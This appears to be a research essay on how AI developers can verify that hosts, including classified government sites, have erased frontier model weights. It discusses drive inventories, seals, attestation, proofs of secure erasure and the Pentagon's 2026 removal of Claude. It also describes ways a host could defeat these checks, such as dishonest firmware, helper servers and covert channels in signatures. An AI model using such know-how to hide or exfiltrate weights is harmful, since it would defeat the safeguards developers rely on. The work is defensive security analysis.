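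The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in October 2020. It criticised the bank for poor oversight of its contractors and subcontractors and for not keeping a proper inventory of the customer data on the devices. In September 2022 the bank's wealth-management business agreed to pay the SEC another $35 million, without admitting or denying findings that concerned the data of about 15 million customers. By then the bank had recovered some of the devices but not the great majority.

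The bank's failure to detect the sale is a more useful lesson than the moving company's inexperience. If the bank had expected a certificate for every serial number, it would have noticed within weeks that thousands were missing or wrong. Instead, it found out a year later, when the buyer wrote to it. A developer could not count on such a warning if a foreign intelligence service bought a drive with frontier weights on it.

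Morgan Stanley did discover a different loss when it replaced servers in its branch offices and a reconciliation of its records showed that 42 were missing. The servers could encrypt their data, but the bank had left the feature off for years, so the missing machines may have held readable customer data. With better inventories, the bank would have learned sooner which servers it had lost, and encryption would have made the loss far less serious.

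The bank's regulators could fine it because laws protect customer data, and customers eventually learned of the loss because other laws require companies to notify them. But a host that loses a drive holding only another company's model weights may have no comparable duty to tell anyone, except under its contract with the developer.

### What the developer receives

There seems to be no public agreement that gives a frontier developer the right to a certificate, a witness or a list of serial numbers for hardware it doesn't control. Such rights may exist, because these contracts are mostly secret. Without them, a developer can expect roughly the following:

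| Where the model runs | Who signs for sanitized hardware | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Government machine, government site | The site's security officer and other officials | Nothing automatically; the records may be classified |
| Cloud company's classified region | The cloud company's staff, under government rules | Perhaps general audit reports, but nothing about particular drives |
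| Developer's own or leased site | The developer's staff or its disposal contractor | The certificates, the inventory and the chance to watch |

Even at its own site, a developer that hires a careless contractor can repeat Morgan Stanley's mistake.

A developer that can negotiate only one thing at someone else's site should ask for a list of the drives' serial numbers. Certificates mean little without this list, and it has to exist from the day the weights arrive because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. A witness is most valuable for drives that failed before anyone could purge them, but sees only the drives the host brings out, so the list is also needed to check whether any are missing.

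A classified site may refuse to share serial numbers because they can reveal what equipment it has and how much. It could instead let a cleared employee of the developer compare the list of serial numbers with the certificates on site and take away only the result. If the developer has no cleared staff, an inspector from another part of the government could do the comparison and report only how many drives are unaccounted for. The developer would learn most of what it needs while the site revealed very little.

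### When only the weights have to go

Hosting contracts often end while the hardware is still usable. The host wants to run another company's model on the same servers the next day, so it has no reason to shred them. Deleting the files leaves the weights in the drives' flash memory, but a full purge would also erase everything else on the drives.

Chandramouli and Hibbard discuss a similar case, in which one customer leaves a shared drive that others still use. They call erasing only that customer's data partial sanitization. The manufacturer's erase commands generally work on whole drives, so the host has to overwrite the data instead, which can't purge a flash drive. Some drives encrypt different sections with different keys, so the host can destroy just the key for the departing customer's section. In their draft, they prefer sanitizing the whole drive where possible, but accept that partial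 sanitization is better than none, especially while the drive stays in the host's possession.

A host can often purge a whole drive without losing other customers' data by first moving that data to other drives, as storage systems routinely do when a drive fails. Suppose pieces of a model sit on 400 drives, each with 5 TB of other data. Moving 5 TB at 1 GB a second takes about 83 minutes. If the host empties and purges ten drives at a time, it can finish all 400 in two or three days and save a sanitize log for each. This needs spare capacity and slows the system down, but it lets the host issue a certificate for each physical drive.

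Destroying one external key that encrypted the whole model would be much faster. NIST's certificate isn't designed for this, since its fields describe a device. The host would have to write its own record, which should cover at least:

- every place where it stored the model, including backups, snapshots and spare drives
- how it removed each copy, and when the last backup expires
- every place that held a copy of the key
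- any modified versions of the model, and whether it has kept them
- the people who checked, including one from outside the team that ran the model

Modified versions of a model may cause the most argument. An agency that has spent a year training a model on its own data will probably see the result as its own work, while the developer sees it as the original weights with small changes. The contract should settle this in advance. The agency may also have to keep some records of how it used the model, but that rarely requires keeping the weights.

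### Claude's removal from the Pentagon's networks

The US Defense Department's break with Anthropic in 2026 was the most prominent case so far of a government removing a frontier model from classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using it.

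Copies of Claude's weights were almost certainly inside the government's secure networks, because a classified network can't send requests to Anthropic's servers. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the software company Palantir had partnered with Anthropic to host Claude there. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another was simple. The Pentagon declined to discuss the specifics.

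The first removal memo, dated March 6, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with no alternative. Alper's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that officials had to give priority to systems that support missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to certify full compliance by the deadline.

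According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), a second memo in April moved the deadline to September 29. Contractors self-reported through an online form. Some may not have known the right answer, because software companies build on each other's products and users can't always tell which ones depend on Claude. Most contractors presumably used Claude over the internet and never had the weights, so their certificates cover use of Claude and provide little evidence about custody of the weights.

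Accounts conflict on when the department stopped using Claude. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the work on Maven, the department's main intelligence platform, had moved months earlier. However, in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline, several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude at the very end of September or start of October, and multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven.

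On October 5, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave the same statement to the trade publication MeriTalk, which reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic declined to comment to the BBC.

None of these accounts describes how anyone removed the weights, whether anyone purged or destroyed a drive, or who confirmed the result. The department's statement concerns the use of Claude. An administrator could have ended that use by switching off access without erasing the weights, which can stay on a drive for years.

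There may be legitimate reasons to keep some copies. If a cloud company's classified region served Claude to other agencies as well, the Pentagon's departure would not require the company to erase it. The lawsuits also gave some offices a reason to delay erasure. In July, Breaking Defense noted that a judge could order the department to undo the removal. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on September 25, but MeriTalk points out that Anthropic could still ask the full court or the Supreme Court to take the case. An office that expected Claude to return might have kept the files to avoid another delivery, though there is no public evidence that any did.

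The department and Anthropic also want different things from a removal. The department is worried about relying on Claude in its systems, which stops being a concern when the last user switches to another model. Anthropic must worry about theft as long as a readable copy exists. Officials could therefore believe in good faith that the job was finished while old weights remained in backups and spare drives.

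Anthropic may have a contract that requires erasure and a signed record, or it may have received private assurances. If it has neither, this is a bad time to ask, because a developer has the most influence before it delivers the weights, when the customer still wants something from it. A developer should settle before delivery what the host will erase at the end and who will sign the record.

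## What a developer can verify from outside

A signed record is only as reliable as the person who signs it, but a developer can also use several other checks, from simple counting to cryptography that is still at the laboratory stage. These checks work much better against a careless host or a thief on its staff than against a host that has decided to keep the weights.

### Counting drives

The developer can tell whether any drive on its list is missing by comparing the list with the certificates and with the drives still in the building. Even if none is missing, the weights may not be safe, because a technician could have copied them to another drive and put the original back.

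The developer has to trust whoever reads the drives' serial numbers. A server can report them over the network in seconds, but a dishonest host could alter the report. A thief can also move a label from one drive to another. An inspector who plugs the drive into their own laptop and compares its electronic serial number with the label would catch both tricks, unless someone had also changed the drive's firmware.

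Checking 1,000 drives this way would take days, so an inspector might choose 100 slots at random. If six drives are missing, the chance of sampling at least one of their slots is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). With a fresh sample every quarter, the chance rises to about 92% over a year.

Odds like these can deter a host that badly wants to avoid exposure. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this idea to AI treaties between rival states. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A cloud company with government contracts has a great deal to lose, but the same odds may not deter a spy on its staff who plans to be abroad by the next count.

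Cankaya also warns that a mismatch doesn't show whether malice or a malfunction caused it. Los Alamos spent months searching for two disks that had never existed, so the host and developer should agree in advance who investigates a discrepancy and what they may see.

### Tamper-evident seals

A seal across a drive bay or a case is supposed to break or change visibly if someone opens it. An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened it between two inspections. A seal doesn't stop a thief, and the developer learns of a theft only at the next inspection.

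The developer has to trust both the inspector and the seal, and many seals are unreliable. A team at Los Alamos tested more than 200 kinds and found ways to defeat them, usually within minutes and with simple tools. Glitter varnish is harder to fake because an inspector can photograph its random pattern and later check the seal against the photo.

Seals are also impractical on servers that staff open every week to replace parts. They work better on transfer cases, bags of failed drives and servers in storage. Cankaya treats seals and cameras as helpful extra layers, but doubts they will give full assurance against a highly capable opponent in the near future, if ever. His design therefore also assumes continuous monitoring with cameras, sensors or vetted guards.

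*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an accelerator could respond to tampering by deleting the key it needs to start, as some commercial security modules already do. It also warns that attackers might take an accelerator apart where its components join and reassemble it, so an intact chip doesn't prove that the whole accelerator is intact.

### Recorded and witnessed destruction

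A video can show that staff put something resembling the right drive into a shredder. The developer has to trust the people who filmed it, because they could have swapped the drive between shots or faked the whole recording.

A few precautions make a video of a drive's destruction harder to fake. The developer can send a random word just before filming starts, for staff to show on camera. Staff can then connect the drive to a reader, show its serial number on the screen, and keep the drive in view until it enters the machine that destroys it, all in one shot. A live video call is better, because the developer can ask to see something unexpected.

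A witness in the room is better than a camera. For each drive, the witness should:

1. compare the serial number on the label, and the one the drive reports if it still works, with the developer's list
2. check that the machine is empty and suitable for that type of drive
3. keep the drive in sight until the machine has destroyed it
4. measure some of the debris
5. sign a record that the host can't change afterwards

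The witness could be a cleared employee of the developer or an outsider both parties accept, such as an inspector from another agency. The developer relies on the witness's honesty and attention, and attention may fade after dozens of drives in one afternoon. A large site should empty its cabinet of failed drives monthly anyway, so monthly visits would suit it.

### Signed erase reports

A witness can watch a drive being shredded, but the result of an erase command isn't visible. The drive's sanitize log records that result, normally in an unsigned file that anyone who handles it can edit.

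A drive with its own private key could sign the log, together with its serial number and a fresh random number from the developer. The developer would then know that a genuine drive had reported a successful purge and that the host hadn't reused an old report. The developer would still have to trust the manufacturer's firmware, because a drive can sign a false report. A valid signature would have made the false report of success in the San Diego tests more convincing.

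Some newer data centre drives can sign a statement of which firmware they run. No widely used standard seems to exist for signing the erase log, so a developer that wants signed logs would have to ask for them before the host buys its drives.

### How attestation works

Signed reports are much further advanced for processors and accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by an AI security company and the developer of Claude, explains how to run a model with confidential computing. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't enter. The developer checks this environment before it releases the key to the weights, roughly as follows:

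1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each important piece of software and records the results. Changing the software changes its hash.
3. The developer sends a fresh random number.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes and the number.
5. The developer checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificates and the random number, then compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.
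6. If everything matches, the developer's key server releases the decryption key to the protected environment.

In many designs the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerators, so the developer needs reports from both kinds of chip. On servers with eight H100 or H200 accelerators, NVIDIA offers a mode that covers all eight and the four switches that connect them. This mode leaves the links between the accelerators unencrypted to improve performance.

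A valid report shows that genuine hardware was running approved software when it answered. The developer has to trust the manufacturer and whoever protects the signing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assign part of that protection to the service provider, which is often the host. The approved software can also be a weakness. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might extract data by combining operations that are each authorized, and that current systems have no mechanism to prevent this.

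The main limitation of attestation for tracking custody is that it describes only a running device. If an accelerator stops responding, it may have failed, or it may have been stored, shredded or stolen. Several accelerators fail each week at a large site, so it is normal for some to stop responding. If the device responds again a month later, the developer learns that it works but not where it has been.

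Attestation is more useful before a drive goes missing. If only the protected environment receives the key, the host's drives should hold the weights only in encrypted form, so losing one matters much less. The accelerator's memory also gets some protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode uses a dedicated security processor to overwrite memory that a program has released. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the rest of the model's lifecycle outside their design, and warn that an insecure backup could defeat it.

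### When the host has physical access

RAND recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks for its two highest security levels. Commercial products generally don't offer that protection. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have broken NVIDIA's confidential computing at low cost.

In 2025, several academic teams attacked the memory bus, the connection between a server's main processor and its memory. They showed that someone with physical access and inexpensive equipment could defeat the memory protection in leading server processors. In some cases they could also obtain attestation keys, which would let an attacker forge a report. The manufacturers usually answer that they never claimed to stop physical attacks.

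This limit is reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers or other tenants in the same cloud. It is a serious problem for a developer when the machine is in the host's own building. Attestation still helps, because the attack takes skill and time at an open server, and guards or a second technician might notice it. But the developer then depends on the host's physical security, which it had hoped to avoid.

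### Proofs of secure erasure

A developer can also check for erasure without a signing key, by filling a device's memory with random data and then testing whether the device still holds all of it. If it does, there is no room left for the weights.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed a way for cheap sensors without security hardware to prove that they have erased their memory. In the simplest version, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory. The device overwrites all of that memory with the bits, then sends them back. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as successful if, at some moment, the device's entire writable memory matches the data in the verifier's memory.

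Suppose the device has n bits of memory and tries to keep s bits of old weights. Only n − s bits are left to record the random data, and they can be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ different states. The device works out its answer from that state, so it can give at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ different answers. The verifier chose from 2ⁿ equally likely strings. The chance of a correct answer is therefore at most:

2ⁿ⁻ˢ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2⁻ˢ

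A device that keeps s bits of its old data has no room for s bits of the random data, so in effect it has to guess them. If it keeps 20 bits, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it keeps 16 bytes (128 bits), it will never succeed in practice. Compressing the random data doesn't help, because random data has no patterns.

Sending all the data back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a message authentication code, a short value that depends on all the data and on a key. The key is at least 128 bits long and is the last part of the random data to arrive, so the device has to store everything else first. If the device only had to compute an ordinary hash, it could process the data as it arrived and discard it, keeping the old weights.

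The verifier can save more work by checking randomly chosen blocks. If a device hasn't stored 1% of the blocks and the verifier checks 512, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4%. (Perito and Tsudik give 99.94%, which doesn't match their formula.) On an accelerator with 141 GB of memory, a thief who kept 1 GB of weights would pass all 2,000 checks about once in 1.5 million attempts.

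### How long a proof takes

Perito and Tsudik tested their method on a sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the code took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

Modern hardware has far more memory, but also much faster connections:

| Device | Data to write | Speed | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 141 GB | 64 GB a second | 2.2 seconds |
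| NVMe drive | 7.68 TB | 7 GB a second | About 18 minutes |

Reading the data back to compute the answer adds more time. The 18-minute figure for the drive assumes that it can sustain its advertised speed. In *Memory Wipes*, an undated post on erasing AI servers, samdorey reports filling a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second. The drive slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB a second overall. At that rate, filling 7.68 TB would take more than 12 hours. Data centre drives usually sustain their speed much better, but a host should measure its own drives before promising to finish in 18 minutes.

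### Where the proof breaks

The calculation assumes that the verifier knows the device's memory capacity. With dishonest firmware, a 7.68 TB drive could store all the random data, keep the 1 TB model in its 1.1 TB of spare flash, and pass every time. Even honest firmware could leave old pieces of the weights in spare or retired blocks. The protocols in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) show that a device has filled its memory with random data. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from showing that a forensic laboratory would find no old data.

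Accelerators have much less hidden memory. An H200 has six 24 GB stacks, or 144 GB, of which 141 GB is available to programs. But the host could modify the hardware, and Perito and Tsudik point out that no software check can rule that out.

A device can also pass the test while keeping the weights if it sends the random data to another machine and gets the answers from there. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the device couldn't communicate with anyone but the verifier during the test, and suggested jamming its radio. In a data centre, staff would have to disconnect the network cables, and the developer would need someone there to confirm that they had.

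Bursuc and colleagues replace this isolation with a time limit. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks and times each reply. A device that has to fetch the block from a distant helper replies too late. This works only if the verifier is closer than the helper. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a developer 1,000 km away must allow at least 10 milliseconds for the round trip, while a server in the next rack can help within microseconds. The developer therefore needs timing equipment in the same building as the device. Cankaya says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet shown that such timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

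No protocol has solved all of these problems. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) reviewed and measured the available methods and found that none was best in every setting. Even a perfect proof would cover only the devices that took part, so it would not rule out a copy of the weights elsewhere, such as on a backup tape.

### Tests on AI hardware

Samdorey tried a proof of erasure on servers with H200 accelerators. The verifier sends a short seed instead of all the random data, and the device calculates the data from the seed using a method from Bursuc and colleagues. Each value depends on earlier ones, so a device that has discarded a value can't quickly recalculate it.

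In one setting, replacing a missing value took at least 65,536 hashes, but the main processor could compute only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply. The extra security required much more computation. A version that treated 130 GiB as a single block had to compute about 2,000 times as many values as it stored, which would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks made the computation much faster.

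From these tests, samdorey estimates that erasing the memory of one server with NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if its 15 TB of drives were erased too. These figures are corrected from the first version of the post, which left out part of the security requirement. The operating system and drivers would still occupy some memory that the test couldn't erase. samdorey expects to keep this below 1 GiB, which is too small to hold a useful share of the weights but more than enough for an encryption key.

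A machine can get help from a nearby server within a millisecond, so staff would have to erase every connected machine in the same session. Samdorey similarly points out that a host that wiped one disk at a time could move the weights to another disk.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to check an accelerator while it is running. The verifier stores random data in the accelerator's memory and queries it at unpredictable times. If the host has moved the data elsewhere to make room, the responses take longer. For example, moving 10 GB across a 64 GB/s link adds about 0.16 seconds. They describe the results as indicators, without cryptographic guarantees. Their hardware fingerprint also can't distinguish two accelerators of the same model.

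Future hardware might make timing unnecessary. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a small chip beneath the HBM stacks that could monitor all memory traffic and attest to the memory's contents. A developer would still have to trust that chip, and manufacturers would need years to add it.

Proofs of erasure currently work best on accelerator memory, where a host needs them least because cutting the power also erases the data. They are weakest on flash drives, which keep their data without power. They are most useful when a server has to stay on for the next customer, or when the developer can't confirm that the power was cut.

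### What a classified site could allow

Many of these checks require information to leave the building, which a classified site may forbid.

| Check | Why the site might refuse | What it could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number list | The list shows what equipment the site has | A comparison on site, with only the result leaving |
| Seals | Photographs and visits reveal the layout | Inspection by cleared staff |
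| Recorded destruction | The recording may itself be classified | A cleared witness |
| Signed erase reports | They contain serial numbers and firmware versions | A check on site |
| Attestation | Regular outbound messages could carry secrets | A key server inside the site |
| Proof of erasure | It needs outside equipment and many messages | A test on site that returns "pass" or "fail" |

The site's concern about outbound messages is reasonable. A digital signature looks like random data, so spyware could hide secrets in it. If a 64-byte signature could carry 32 hidden bytes, one report a minute would leak about 46 KB a day, or roughly 20 pages of text. The timing of a message can also carry information.

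Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analysed measurements of nuclear warheads and gave inspectors only a go/no-go result. He suggests that the site's own equipment should receive any messages that have to leave and resend them in batches or at random times to remove hidden signals. The sender can compare what it sent with what the site passed on.

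The same approach could work for the drive list. When the weights arrive, the site could add a long random number to its list and give the developer a 32-byte hash of the result. The hash wouldn't reveal how many drives there were, but if the site later changed the list, it would no longer match the hash. A cleared inspector could check the list against both the racks and the hash.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to audit an AI cluster's network traffic. Equipment on every cable would send out only hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand to examine the matching data inside a secure facility. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. This could reveal weights leaving over the network, but not on a storage device that someone carries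 out. A classified site would also need to be confident that nothing except the hashes got out.

Attestation can work without outbound messages if the developer puts a tamper-resistant key server inside the site. The server would check the accelerators' reports and release the key only to approved software. The host would also have physical control of this server, so the developer would be relying on its tamper protection instead of its distance from the host.

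The site has good reasons to refuse serial-number lists, recordings and a live connection, but those reasons don't justify refusing a cleared witness or a yes-or-no answer once a year, which would reveal very little. The developer can accept less frequent evidence from a site that never releases an intact drive.

A government determined to keep the weights could still pass all these checks by making an extra copy before the first count. If the developer considers that a serious possibility, it shouldn't deliver the model.
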